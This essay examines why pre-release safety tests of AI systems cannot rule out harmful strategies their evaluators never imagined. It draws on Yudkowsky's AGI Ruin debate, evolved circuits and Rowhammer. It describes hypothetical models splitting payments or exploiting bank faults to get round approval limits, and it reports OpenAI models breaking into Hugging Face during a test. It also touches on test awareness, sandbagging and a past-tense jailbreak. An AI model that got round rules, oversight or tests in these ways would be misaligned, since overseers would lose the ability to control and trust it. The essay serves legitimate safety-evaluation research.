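# Testing AI Systems for Strategies Their Evaluators Cannot Imagine

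## What a safety test of an AI system can show

The companies that build the most capable AI models, known as frontier models, test them for dangerous behaviour before releasing them. Government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute and private firms such as Apollo Research do the same. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than a hundred experts, notes that companies and governments base decisions about releasing a model partly on the results of these tests (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026).

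Someone has to think of a test before it can be run. If a system is better than its testers at finding ways to do harm, they may not have thought to test for the ones that matter most. How serious this problem is depends on what a test can establish.

### The parts of a test

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to let an AI model pay its suppliers, and an evaluator (the person, team or AI system that designs and judges a test) wants to know whether the model will respect the limits on its authority. She builds a simulated finance department and gives the model an email account, a ledger and a payment tool that needs a manager's approval for anything above 10,000 dollars. She then asks the model to pay a 14,000-dollar invoice that is due at five o'clock, while the manager is on a plane. The model can wait for the manager, write to the manager's deputy, or get round the rule by splitting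 the bill into two payments of 7,000 dollars.

She runs the scene 200 times. A second AI model reads the log of each run and scores it from 0 (kept to the rule) to 3 (broke the rule and hid it). The company has decided in advance that the tested model will not get the payment tool if more than one run scores 2 or higher.

The test consists of a scenario, some tools, a target model (the system under test), a judge and a threshold. Real judges are much like the invented one. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.4 score other models' outputs from 0 to 3 for signs that the model knew it was being tested, and told it to choose the lower score when in doubt. Such an instruction reduces false alarms but increases missed cases, so a test's result depends on the judge as well as the target.

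*Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) breaks the usual procedure into four steps. Evaluators first list the ways a system could cause harm, which they call threat vectors. They then design proxy tasks, which are safe stand-ins for the dangerous behavior, and try to get the model to do them. If it can, that triggers some action, such as holding back the release. The invoice task is one such proxy. The company cares less about that one bill than about what the model does whenever a rule prevents it from finishing a job.

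### Capability and propensity

In the finance test, the evaluator wants to know what the model would do, which researchers call a propensity. Many other tests concern capabilities, or what a model can do, such as finding and exploiting a software vulnerability.

The difference goes deeper than the wording, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put it into mathematics. For capabilities they start from a standard model in educational testing, in which a system of ability θ succeeds at a task of difficulty b with probability

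P = σ(a(θ − b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The number a sets how sharply success rises as ability passes difficulty. The curve only ever climbs: more ability never hurts. A propensity can be too weak or too strong, so they replace the single difficulty with a band that runs from b₁ to b₂, and multiply two curves together:

P = A · σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ)).

A is a scaling factor that brings the top of the resulting hill to 1. They also steepen the sides when the band is narrow. Their example is a choice between 10 dollars for certain, a 50% chance of 30 dollars, and a 1% chance of 500 dollars. The middle option is worth 15 dollars on average and the long shot only 5. A reckless system takes the long shot and an overcautious one takes the sure 10 dollars, and both choose wrongly even though they can do the arithmetic.

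When an evaluator tests a capability, she wants the model's best performance, so she gives it every help she can think of. When she tests a propensity, she keeps the task easy, as Romero-Alvarado and colleagues did with their question sets, so that a bad answer cannot come from incompetence. If a model splits the invoice because it misread the limit, the result is evidence about its competence, not its propensity to break rules.

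Propensity testing is much newer than capability testing. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on a model for programming, includes several capability tests but only one propensity test, which covers honesty. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measured four propensities, including a preference for red over blue. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) has since added more, drawn from earlier psychometric work on AI. Measuring a preference for red is a sensible way to start checking that the method works, but it is a long way from measuring whether a model would deceive an auditor.

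For the most serious risks, evaluators need both kinds of result. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI systems could escape human control only if they had the capabilities to undermine it, a propensity to use those capabilities that way, and a deployment that gave them the opportunity.

In red-teaming, people or automated systems act as adversaries and look for weaknesses, changing their approach as they learn how the target responds. This makes red-teaming more flexible than a fixed set of questions, but it also makes the results depend on the team. Bengio and colleagues report that the team's make-up, its instructions, the number of rounds and the available tools can all change what it finds, and that failing to find weaknesses does not show that the risk is low.

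### Why a pass is worth less than a failure

Suppose the model splits the invoice in three of the 200 runs. Unless the judge misread the logs, the evaluator now knows the model can do this, and no number of runs without it would change that. She still does not know how often it would happen in a real finance department, since what a model does in a staged scene may not carry over to ordinary use.

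Now suppose that the model never splits the invoice. She knows that this model, with these tools and this wording, left this invoice intact 200 times. She has learned nothing directly about whether it would change the supplier's record, talk a junior colleague into approving the payment, or do something with the ledger that she has never thought of. A single failure would have proved that a behaviour exists, but passing the test puts a bound only on the behaviour she tested.

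Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a system's capabilities but never an upper one. Their best evidence concerns GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that is now old. On CyberSecEval 2, a set of security tests, it exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common type of memory error in software. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that lets a model use tools and work in steps. The model then exploited 71% of the overflows at the first attempt. When it had several attempts, it exploited all of them, twenty times the original rate.

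Evaluators can test a model's propensities with a honeypot, a scene in which the model could do harm and seemingly get away with it. Barnett and Thiergart hold that a honeypot can expose a badly behaved system but can never give robust evidence of a well-behaved one. That seems slightly too strong as a general rule. They accept elsewhere that a score on a standard set of questions predicts the score on further questions from the same set. Similarly, if the situations in real use came from the same pool as the test scenes, a long run of passes would put a statistical upper limit on the failure rate. But a real company's finance department will produce situations that no evaluator put in the pool, and a capable system can produce some of them itself.

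A pass can also mislead if the model recognises that it is in a test and behaves accordingly. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and it undermines the assumption behind all testing that behaviour in a test is informative about behaviour in use. Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator that declined to give a verdict on a frontier model's alignment for this reason. Evaluation awareness and missing scenarios can occur together, but solving one problem would not solve the other. If the evaluator made her pretend finance department indistinguishable from a real one, the setting would no longer reveal the test, but she would still have tested only the invoice scenario.

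### The assumptions behind a pass

Developers nevertheless use passed tests to argue that a model is safe. A formal argument of this kind is called a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. When the evidence includes test results, the safety case must also justify the inference that a model that did not do something during testing will not do it in deployment.

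Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote both their papers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, set out what that connection requires. For a model that already exists they name three assumptions:

- Comprehensive threat modelling: the evaluators have considered every relevant route to harm, including any that the system could find and they did not.
- Valid proxy tasks: a system that fails the stand-in task could not succeed at the dangerous one by some other path.
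- Adequate elicitation: the evaluators have drawn out what the system can really do. The GPT-4 Turbo case shows this one failing.

They add seven more assumptions for forecasts about models that do not exist yet, including that warning signs will appear early enough for someone to act on them. They propose to regulators that developers publish these assumptions and justify them to outside experts, and that development stop where the justification is inadequate.

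The assumptions are harder to justify when the worry is the model acting on its own than when it is a criminal using the model. A criminal can exploit only the routes he can find, and evaluators may be able to outdo him because they can test a version of the model without safety training, or train it further on the dangerous task, while he gets only the public product. When the model acts on its own, evaluators have no human opponent to measure themselves against. Barnett and Thiergart write that AI systems "may notice threat vectors that humans do not."

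The other assumptions depend on the first, comprehensive threat modelling. Evaluators can improve a poor proxy task, or put more effort into elicitation as Project Naptime did, but only for a threat that someone has already identified. The coverage gap of a set of tests consists of the dangerous situations and strategies that none of the tests exercise. Evaluators cannot determine the size of this gap from the tests they ran.

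### Testing before release and risk in use

Barnett and Thiergart's 2024 paper is sceptical and comes from an institute worried about catastrophe. Bengio and colleagues, who had a much broader panel behind them with nominees from over 30 countries, reached a similar conclusion. They describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's performance in tests before release does not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice. Test scores often overstate how well a system will do real work, and tests can also miss dangers.

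Poor measurement is part of the explanation. Many benchmarks, the standard question sets developers use to compare models, do not measure the skill they are meant to measure, since a model can often reach the right multiple-choice answer by a shortcut. A model can also score well and still behave badly. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, researchers tuned language models to sound warm, and the models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their benchmark scores hardly differed from those of more reliable models.

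Before a system's release, testers cannot anticipate every way it may fail, because its possible uses are too many and too varied. In the report's example, researchers got past models' safety training by putting harmful requests into the past tense, a method they could find by trying it, without superhuman cunning.

More time and better access would help with gaps of that kind, but evaluators have been getting less of both. In July 2026, Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* reported that some testers had only days with a new model instead of the weeks they used to have, often through a single connection with a usage cap that they shared with other testers. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, argued that testing just before release is too late, since a capable and badly aligned model would do its harm during training or in the developer's own tests. In one recent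 case that Axios reported, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test.

A longer test window only lets evaluators try more of what they can think of. Whether that is enough depends on how their abilities compare with the system's. A system is more capable than its evaluators in the relevant sense if, in some domain that matters for safety, it can find options that they would not find with the tools, colleagues and time they have. Bengio and colleagues call the abilities of current AI "jagged" because it gets excellent results on some hard tasks but fails at some simple ones. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes the related point that people can lose adequate control of a system even if it does not surpass them in every cognitive domain. A model that knows more than its testers about flaws in payment software,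 and less about everything else, is more capable in the sense that matters for the finance test.

The evaluator has advantages even then. She chooses the scenario, can run it 200 times with small changes, and reads the logs afterwards. But none of this adds an option she cannot think of to her list. If a system outperforms its evaluators in the domain where the danger lies, so that they cannot list its best options there, can they still find out through any test or measurement whether it would take one of them?

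## The argument that the worst strategies go untested

There is a well-known argument that evaluators cannot test for strategies they cannot imagine, at least not with scenario tests alone. Its core comes from *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky's list of 43 reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI. MIRI, the institute where Barnett and Thiergart worked, hosts the list on its website. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

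In item 28, Yudkowsky writes that a powerful AI "searches parts of the option space we don't", so people cannot foresee everything it might do. Item 29 adds that an AI's outputs take effect through a real world that people only partly understand, and that they therefore "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". According to item 30, an AI that does what people cannot yet do will succeed by "figuring out things about the world we don't know", much as an air conditioner would baffle a thirteenth-century reader of its plans. Applied to testing, the argument has five premises:

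1. A scenario test shows how a system behaves only in the situations that someone put into it.
2. A system more capable than its evaluators will consider options that are missing from those situations.
3. A system that pursues an end selects among its options, so its choices do not fall evenly across the tested and the untested ones.
4. Good conduct in the tested situations does not settle what the system will do once the other options are open to it.
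5. The first use of such an option may be irreversible.

If all five hold, a system can pass every test its evaluators devise and then do something disastrous that no test covered, and nobody gets a second try. The conclusion is only that passing the tests cannot rule out such a disaster, not that one will happen.

This problem differs from evaluation awareness and from sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to hide an ability, because the system need not deceive anyone. Yudkowsky lists deception separately, as item 31. A candid model could leave the invoice alone in all 200 runs because it saw no way around the rule that was worth taking, then find one months later.

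Running the same scene more times would not help either. If 200 independent runs produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate in that scene is below about 1.5%. With 20,000 such runs, the limit drops to about 0.015%, but neither limit applies to options that are unavailable in that scene.

### Options that nobody listed

The first premise is less secure than it looks, because a scenario can contain options its author never noticed. The model in the finance test has an email account, so it could ask the supplier to cancel the invoice and send two smaller ones, even if the evaluator never thought of that. OpenAI's models went much further when they broke into Hugging Face during a safety test. Evaluators have good reason to build open-ended environments, because these test more than their designers had in mind.

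Still, somebody has to build the test environment. The simulated supplier answers emails only as its script allows, and the simulated bank has none of the real bank's flaws, so a strategy that depends on one of those flaws cannot show up. The judge also limits the test, because if its instructions mention only split payments and false ledger entries, it may score some other trick as honest work. A test therefore shows only behaviour that its environment allows and its judge can recognise, which is all premise 1 requires.

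Yudkowsky supports premise 2 with the example of AlphaZero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself and surpassed all accumulated human knowledge of the game in about a day. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano (2022), in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calls Yudkowsky "wildly overconfident" that AI systems will understand many things that people do not. Christiano suggests that the systems might know much the same things as people but slightly better, or might understand less and make up for it with speed.

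Some experience with recent models supports him. *Reevaluating AGI ruin in 2026*, an April 2026 essay by a writer who signs as lc, describes models that were much better than lc at security research but did almost nothing lc would not have understood if they had narrated it. That counts against Yudkowsky's claim, under item 30, that an AI whose plans people can fully follow in a domain must be much weaker than people in that domain.

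But understanding what a model did is much easier than predicting it. The same models could read an application's entire source code and try dozens of edge cases very quickly. A tester in lc's position would not have listed all of those cases, even though the models could find them through speed and persistence, without knowing anything that a person could not know. That is enough to defend premise 2 against the objection. The objection is stronger against items 29 and 30, which concern plans that people could not judge even after reading them, though one person's experience in April 2026 is weak evidence about later and stronger models.

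The premise fails when there are few options. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* points out that a person can go through every square in tic-tac-toe. An evaluator could do the same for an AI that can only pay a bill or refer it to a manager, but a company would have little use for such a limited assistant.

### A thousand ways round a rule

Security engineers encountered something like the third premise long ago. In *Programming Satan's Computer*, Anderson and Needham ask why people kept finding bugs in cryptographic protocols years after publication, even though the protocols had only two to five messages. They answer that a hostile opponent can alter the messages at will, so the programmer in effect faces a computer whose answers are "subtly and maliciously wrong at the most inconvenient possible moment". Schneier, in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, contrasts this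 with "Murphy's computer", which has only random errors. A program that withstands thousands of random faults can still fail on the one input an attacker picks.

An AI model chooses how to complete its task, even if it isn't working against its testers. Suppose there are 1,000 ways to get around a finance department's approval rule. If the evaluators have thought of 900 and tested them all, their coverage is 90%, and the other 100 are the coverage gap.

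If a system chooses among routes with equal probability and evaluators have examined 90% of them, about 90 of every 100 attempts will use an examined route and about ten will use an unexamined one. For such a system, the share of routes examined is a good estimate of the share of attempts covered.

An optimiser ranks all 1,000 routes by how well they serve its goal and takes the best one every time. If the ranking is unrelated to what the evaluators thought of, the best route has a 10% chance of lying in the gap, the same as each route the random chooser picks. But because the optimiser always takes the same route, either all of its 100 attempts go through the gap or none do.

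The ranking probably does depend on what the evaluators thought of, though it is hard to say in which direction. They may have listed the most effective routes first because those were the obvious ones, which would leave the gap full of poor options. On the other hand, a route that nobody watches is better for that very reason if the system expects someone to stop it. Let w be the number of times likelier each untested route is than each tested one to come out on top. The chance that the optimiser's choice lies in the gap is then

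100w / (900 + 100w) = w / (9 + w).

This gives the original 10% when w = 1, 50% when w = 9, and about 1% when w = 1/9.

If the evaluators acted on their results and closed all 900 tested routes, by withdrawing permissions and adding alarms, a random chooser would fail nine times in ten. The optimiser would rule out the closed routes and make all its attempts through the best of the 100 untested ones, yet the evaluators would get a perfect result if they reran their 900 tests.

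| Chooser | Routes still open | Attempts through the gap, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random chooser | All 1,000 | About 10 |
| Optimiser, with w = 1 | All 1,000 | None (90% likely) or all 100 (10% likely) |
| Optimiser | The 100 untested | All 100 |

Closing routes is still worth doing, because it may remove every route that serves the optimiser's objective better than waiting for the manager. Suppose there are ten such routes, scattered at random among the 1,000. The chance that all ten were among the 900 closed is about 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, and in that case the model waits for the manager. Otherwise at least one better route remains, and the model takes it. With thirty such routes, the chance of having closed them all drops to about 4%.

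Arbital describes the same process with a series of bans. Programmers give an AI the goal of making people happy, and it plans to give them heroin. When they forbid that, it turns to cocaine, and when they forbid every known drug, it starts to design a new one. Later it plans to pay people to administer the heroin, and then to advertise it. Each ban stops the behaviour it names, but the AI finds another that is close to it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the AI chose the banned behaviour because it scored highly, and something very similar will probably score almost as well. Arbital notes that people do this too. When a law bans a profitable scheme, businesses switch to a near copy that is just within the letter of the law.

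Christiano objected, in a comment on the Arbital page, that nobody sensible would build a system to maximise something subject to a list of bans, because such a design looks "totally doomed". Yudkowsky answered that he expected other designs to end up maximising over a wide range of options too. Neither could prove his forecast, but the third premise does not depend on a perfect optimiser. A model that tries a second route when the first is closed, then a third, already behaves more like the bottom row of the table than the top one.

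Besides closing routes, developers train a model to respect the rule. A model that has learned to respect the rule itself will also leave the other 100 routes alone. The fourth premise is only that the tests cannot settle whether it has learned this. Arbital's *Context disaster* explains how tests can mislead: the same preferences that lead to a good choice from a narrow set of options can lead to a bad one from a wider set. Christiano and lc reply that the set widens in small steps, with developers training and correcting the model as it improves. lc writes that the methods used on GPT-3 don't need to work on GPT-5.4, as long as the jump from roughly GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4 is manageable. A commenter on the essay objected that danger could stay at zero through many equal steps in capability and then rise sharply during the next one. That seems right for options that arrive all at once, as when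 a model finds a password it previously lacked.

### When there is no second try

A company can usually recover from a bad payment by getting the money back and adding the trick to its list of tests. Engineers in most fields learn from failures in this way. The fifth premise is that some options would make this impossible. Yudkowsky calls the first use of a system with such options the "first critical try". He writes that people can learn from weaker systems beforehand, but they "can no longer update on sufficiently catastrophic errors".

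Christiano agrees that there is a first critical try, but says Yudkowsky wrongly infers from this that nobody can learn anything about alignment by experiment before it. Researchers already have small-scale models of alignment failures to study. Christiano also expects warnings, because before any AI can overpower people with a spectacular invention, other AIs will have done slightly less impressive things in plain view.

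In item 13, Yudkowsky guesses that about half of the alignment problems of a superintelligence will first appear only after systems have begun to fake good behaviour for their programmers. He allows that people could try to rehearse such problems by bringing them out early, provided that they correctly forecast all of them. This condition brings the dispute back to the second premise, because somebody has to think of a failure before anyone can rehearse it. Christiano has the stronger argument where a rehearsal only needs the right kind of failure, since researchers can study how a model comes to deceive its trainers without knowing which lie a future model will tell.

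The argument also depends heavily on how many of the untested options are irreversible. In the finance department, few would be. For those few, and for their equivalents in a weapons laboratory or a power grid, a test after the fact comes too late. Where the harm is reversible, the first four premises still hold, but evaluators can learn from a serious mistake and add a new test.

### Agreement on the option space, disagreement on the danger

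*DeepMind alignment team opinions on AGI ruin arguments* summarises what eight members of Google DeepMind's alignment team thought of Yudkowsky's list in 2022. Item 28, on the large option space, was among the items with the most agreement, and nobody commented on it. Item 30, which they condensed to the claim that no output people can check is powerful enough to save the world, was among the most controversial. One respondent disagreed, arguing that checking is easier than inventing. Another rejected the underlying idea that safety requires a "pivotal act", a step that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AI.

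The poll covered eight people from one team, so it cannot represent the views of the whole field. They also noted that people often agreed with a statement but disagreed about how much it added to the risk, and a single rating could not show both. For example, Item 14, that some problems may first appear only in fully dangerous settings, also drew wide agreement, but one respondent called it "misleadingly true" because researchers can create similar cases before the first critical try. The organiser later expected the overall pattern still to hold, perhaps with somewhat more disagreement, but had not repeated the poll.

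Rohin Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, made a similar but fuller case on the 80,000 Hours podcast in December 2025. Speaking for himself, he said that developers would see many of the problems in advance and address them. His examples were the difficulty of overseeing a very capable system and the need to understand what goes on inside it. Researchers can study both on today's models, try a remedy and improve it, without having to foresee the particular strategy a later system might choose.

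Shah also doubts that training will by default produce the goals that make the coverage gap most dangerous. He expects companies to train models on tasks that last a week or a month at most, which would teach a model to get as much reward as it can within that time. Plans to take over the world need a much longer horizon. This is a fair objection to the most extreme version of the third premise. A model with a one-week horizon could still split an invoice, or do something worse, to finish its task on time, but it would have less reason to look for an option that gives it lasting power.

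He concedes that at some point AI systems go from being too weak to take over to being strong enough, and that safety methods have to keep working after that change. A system that knows when it will be strong enough might behave well until then. He also takes little comfort from the good behaviour of current models, since they do not yet pose the problems that originally worried him. Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, also published Shah's view that capabilities rise fairly smoothly, while a model's tendency to do bad things can change a lot from one version to the next, because small changes late in training can have big effects. This weakens the reassurance that lc drew from small steps, since a modest gain in ability may come with a large change in what the model is inclined to do with it.

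Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, is more worried about the move from human-level to superhuman systems. In a conversation recorded in June 2026, which Reed (2026) summarises, he said that the AI companies' alignment plans might work, but that there was no compelling evidence they would keep working after that move. Shah responds to the uncertainty by working on problems that are already visible. Irving also wants a much broader research programme, and he wants companies to slow down now to allow time for it.

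## Strategies evaluators cannot predict, conceive or recognise

An evaluator can miss a dangerous strategy in three ways. The strategy is *unpredicted* if she had considered it but expected the system to choose something else. It is *unconceived* if nobody had thought of it, although she would see the danger once shown it. It is *unrecognisable* if she could read the full plan in advance and still not foresee that it would succeed, because it depends on facts she does not know.

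All three could occur in the finance test:

| Grade | What the model does | What the evaluator lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Unpredicted | Changes the supplier's record, a trick on her list, when she expected it to split the invoice | A correct forecast |
| Unconceived | Asks the supplier to cancel the invoice and send two smaller ones | The idea |
| Unrecognisable | Pays six small bills in an order that sets off an unknown fault in the bank's software, which then lets the large payment through | Knowledge of the fault |

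She can prepare for strategies she doesn't predict by testing everything on her list, however unlikely it seems. This doesn't help with strategies she hasn't conceived of, but a careful reader of the model's plans or logs would probably notice the request for two smaller invoices. Reading doesn't help with the six small bills, which appear in the log as ordinary payments, so she would discover the problem only after the money had gone.

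A strategy's grade depends on who evaluates it and when. An engineer at the bank who knew about the fault would have recognised the plan at once, and might already have had it on a list.

### Chess, tic-tac-toe and the air conditioner

A beginner who plays chess against Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, can list every legal move and be nearly certain that she will lose, but she can't predict which move the machine will make. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* explains that if she could predict exactly where Deep Blue would move, she could play at least as well by making those moves herself. Arbital calls this Vingean unpredictability, after the science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge.

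Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, puts the same idea as a short proof by contradiction. If a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions, she could make the same decisions herself, which would make her as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so no person can accurately predict its decisions.

The proof shows only that not every decision can be predicted. Some are still easy to predict, such as a chess move when only one is legal. The proof also does not cover predicting a system by running a copy of it. A beginner could run a second Deep Blue to find out what the first would probably play, without getting any better at chess. Evaluators can do the same with the target model, which helps when their forecasts are bad but not when they lack the relevant ideas.

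Yampolskiy accepts that people can still predict a smarter system better than chance. Deep Blue's developers could not foresee its moves, but they knew it would try to win. Such predictions are useful, because a beginner who expects to lose can refuse to bet on the game. But they require knowing the system's goal, which is obvious for a chess computer, whereas evaluators run propensity tests because they don't know what the target model is trying to achieve.

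Within its rules, tic-tac-toe is too small for strategies of any of the three grades. There are at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1 = 362,880 orders in which to fill the nine squares, and a person who knows the basic strategy can always force a draw, even against a perfect player. Arbital adds that this holds only if the machine can't use its transistors as a radio, get onto the internet and pay a bystander to punch its opponent. The computer is a physical object, so it may have many more options than the game's rules allow.

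The air conditioner is Yudkowsky's usual example of the third grade, and in Arbital's version the observer lives in the eleventh century. If he wants a cooler house, he can understand running river water over its surfaces, even if he hadn't thought of it. But he would not recognise a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution. He doesn't know how the pressure of a gas is related to its temperature, or that electricity can drive a compressor, and being cleverer would not help him much without those facts.

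Yudkowsky divides the subject differently, calling an agent *cognitively uncontainable* when people cannot think of all the strategies it might use. The term covers every strategy the evaluator failed to list. Vingean unpredictability is the classic cause, but according to Arbital, a system less competent than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches where they don't. An agent is *strongly* uncontainable when it uses facts people lack to form strategies they could not recognise in advance as successful. This matches the third grade, except that Arbital's definition refers to what the agent *knows*, while the best-documented examples come from a search process that had no knowledge.

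### A circuit that broke the rules of circuit design

Digital engineers treat the parts of a chip as logic gates, which take in zeros and ones and give out a zero or a one. The transistors inside a gate are analogue devices whose voltages vary continuously. Engineers can ignore this because they follow design rules, such as keeping everything in step with a shared clock. In *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, Thompson (1996) tried to find out what a search would produce without these rules.

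Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that a computer can rewire by loading a string of bits into its memory. The circuit had to tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone using only 100 cells in a corner of the chip. He allowed no clock or external timing parts, either of which would have made the task trivial. Each cell reacts within a few nanoseconds, about a hundred thousand times faster than the waves it had to time, and he reports that many people thought the task impossible.

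The search began with 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. A computer loaded each string onto the real chip, played it ten half-second tones, each at one of two pitches, and scored the difference between the average outputs for the two pitches. It copied the best string unchanged into the next generation and bred the other 49 from the higher scorers, making an average of 2.7 random changes to each. None of the first 50 circuits could distinguish the pitches at all. By generation 2,550, the output had waveforms that, in Thompson's words, "would seem utterly absurd to a digital designer". By about generation 4,100, the best circuit did the task without a visible fault.

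To find out how the circuit worked, Thompson first traced the wiring and removed everything that had no path to the output, which left about half of the cells and wires. He then had a program freeze randomly chosen cells at a constant value and keep each one frozen if the circuit still performed as well. Only 32 cells turned out to matter. Some of these had no connection that could influence the output, yet the circuit got worse when he froze them. One was essential even though its output went nowhere. Thompson guessed that these cells affected their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or through electromagnetic coupling.

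Even with the complete wiring diagram, a digital engineer would have predicted that this circuit would fail, so it was unrecognisable to him in the full sense. The program that found it was not more intelligent than he was. It made random changes and kept whatever scored well. Because it tested every candidate on a real chip, the circuits it kept could use physical effects that were missing from everyone's model of the chip, including the programmer's.

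The search took two to three weeks and about 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 trials. The resulting circuit was also fragile. It worked over the range of about 10°C that the chip had experienced during the search, but began making errors when Thompson warmed the chip with a light bulb or opened the laboratory windows on a cool evening. When he moved the circuit to a different corner of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. A strategy that depends on such fine physical detail may fail when the detail changes. But another 100 generations restored perfect performance in the new corner, so adapting the circuit took far fewer trials than finding it.

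### A radio nobody asked for

Paul Layzell's experiments a few years later came close to Arbital's joke about tic-tac-toe. He wanted a circuit of ten transistors that would oscillate at 25 kHz without the capacitors that normally supply the timing. The search found one in half of his 20 runs. Some of the other circuits also scored well, but an oscilloscope showed only a weak, unsteady signal and no oscillation. These circuits seem to have picked up and amplified radio signals from computers in the same laboratory, according to Bird and Layzell's *The Evolved Radio and its Implications*.

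Such a circuit needs an aerial, and the search had made one from the copper tracks of the circuit board and an open switch. The researchers confirmed that the input was extremely sensitive. In many of these circuits, the output voltage rose when someone brought a hand near and fell again if that person touched an electrical earth. The scoring rule partly explains why the search produced such circuits. Layzell had to reward a strong output even if it was only noise, because otherwise the search never got started. The radio signals also stayed steady for the two milliseconds over which he sampled them, which was long enough to score well.

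Other circuits used the equipment around them. Some relied on the oscilloscope measuring them as a path to earth and stopped working when Layzell unplugged it. Others stopped when someone disconnected a soldering iron on a nearby workbench.

The evolved radio is a less clear case of the third grade than Thompson's circuit, because radio reception is textbook physics. An engineer who saw only the switch settings would not have recognised a receiver, but he would have understood immediately if someone had told him that the tracks made a good aerial and that the computers nearby were transmitting. Evaluators are probably ignorant of such local facts, for example about a particular bank or power station, much more often than they are ignorant of the laws of nature.

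Bird and Layzell conclude that whoever writes a simulation has to specify every way the simulated device can interact with its surroundings, and includes only what seems relevant. No search inside a simulation could have found the radio, because nobody would have simulated the computers' emissions. Safety tests have the same limitation, which is why the simulated bank in the finance test lacks the real bank's flaws.

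### Reading memory until it changes

Computer security relies on memory isolation, which means that reading or writing at one address should not change the data at any other. Without it, a program could interfere with another program's data or with the operating system that is supposed to restrain it. For years, the memory chips in ordinary computers did not reliably provide this isolation.

Memory chips known as DRAM store each bit as a charge in a tiny capacitor. The capacitors leak, so the chip refreshes them at least every 64 milliseconds. They are arranged in rows, and to read any part of a row, the chip has to open the whole row by raising the voltage on a wire called the wordline. Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014), in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them*, showed that opening and closing the same row many times makes some capacitors in neighbouring rows leak faster. If a capacitor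 loses too much charge before the next refresh, its bit flips. In the worst chips this took 139,000 openings. A chip can open and close a row about every 50 nanoseconds, so that many openings take about seven milliseconds, well within the 64 milliseconds between refreshes.

Kim and colleagues' demonstration program had six instructions. It read two addresses in different rows, cleared both from the processor's cache so that the next read would go to the chip again, waited for this to finish, and started over. It wrote nothing to memory and needed no special privileges. A version that read only one address caused no errors, because the row stayed open. They found cells they could disturb in 110 of the 129 memory modules they tested, including every module made in 2012 or 2013.

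A security reviewer who read those six instructions in 2010 would have seen a pointless program that only read its own data. A mathematical proof that the program could not alter anyone else's memory would not have helped, because it would have assumed isolation that the hardware lacked. The effect, now called Rowhammer, best matches the third grade among these cases because attackers went on to use it. In 2015 Google's Project Zero published the first real exploit, and later attacks took complete control of computers.

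By the time of the 2014 Rowhammer paper, some specialists would have understood the six instructions. Manufacturers had known since the first commercial DRAM chip that cells can disturb each other, and they screened their products for it. Intel filed patents on "row hammer" in 2012. Mutlu (2023) recalls in *Retrospective* that his group came to Rowhammer because it was already studying how memory fails as its parts shrink, and had seen similar errors in flash memory. An evaluator can draw on the knowledge of the best-informed person she can reach, which is a good reason to consult specialists before declaring a plan harmless.

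Rowhammer has been much harder to eliminate than to recognise. Makers of memory-testing software immediately added it to their tests. Chip manufacturers built in protection and advertised their next generation as free of the problem, but in 2020 Mutlu and his colleagues got past this protection by hammering many rows at once. In 2023 they described a related effect, RowPress, in which holding a row open for a long time disturbs its neighbours after far fewer openings than Rowhammer needs. *JENGA* (2026) mentions another, ColumnDisturb, and describes an attack that uses some Rowhammer defences against systems that depend on precise timing.

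Researchers could also attack and defend the chips without understanding the physics. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) found that the leading physical model was still wrong about a basic point. The model predicted that hammering the rows on both sides of a cell would turn ones into zeros but largely suppress flips from zero to one, whereas real chips show both. The paper offers new simulations that fit the measurements. For twelve years, engineers had worked mostly from tables of what the chips did under test. Evaluators could do the same with a strange effect in an AI system, provided they have seen it happen.

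### How far unknown regularities could take a system

These three cases show that unrecognisable strategies exist and that a simple search can find them, but none involved an AI trying to get past an evaluator. They also don't show how much a capable AI could do with such strategies, which probably varies greatly between domains.

Yudkowsky's main candidate for a domain full of unknown regularities is the human mind. In item 36 of his list, on MIRI's website, he points to optical illusions, hypnosis, psychosis and the afterimages that follow a strong stimulus, and concludes that "the human operators are not secure systems". These examples show that brains respond to some inputs in unexpected ways, but most of the effects are weak or hard to direct. An illusion can make someone misjudge the length of a line, but making an accountant approve a payment would take a much stronger and more precise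 effect. The examples are much better evidence that psychology is poorly understood than that it contains a powerful exploit.

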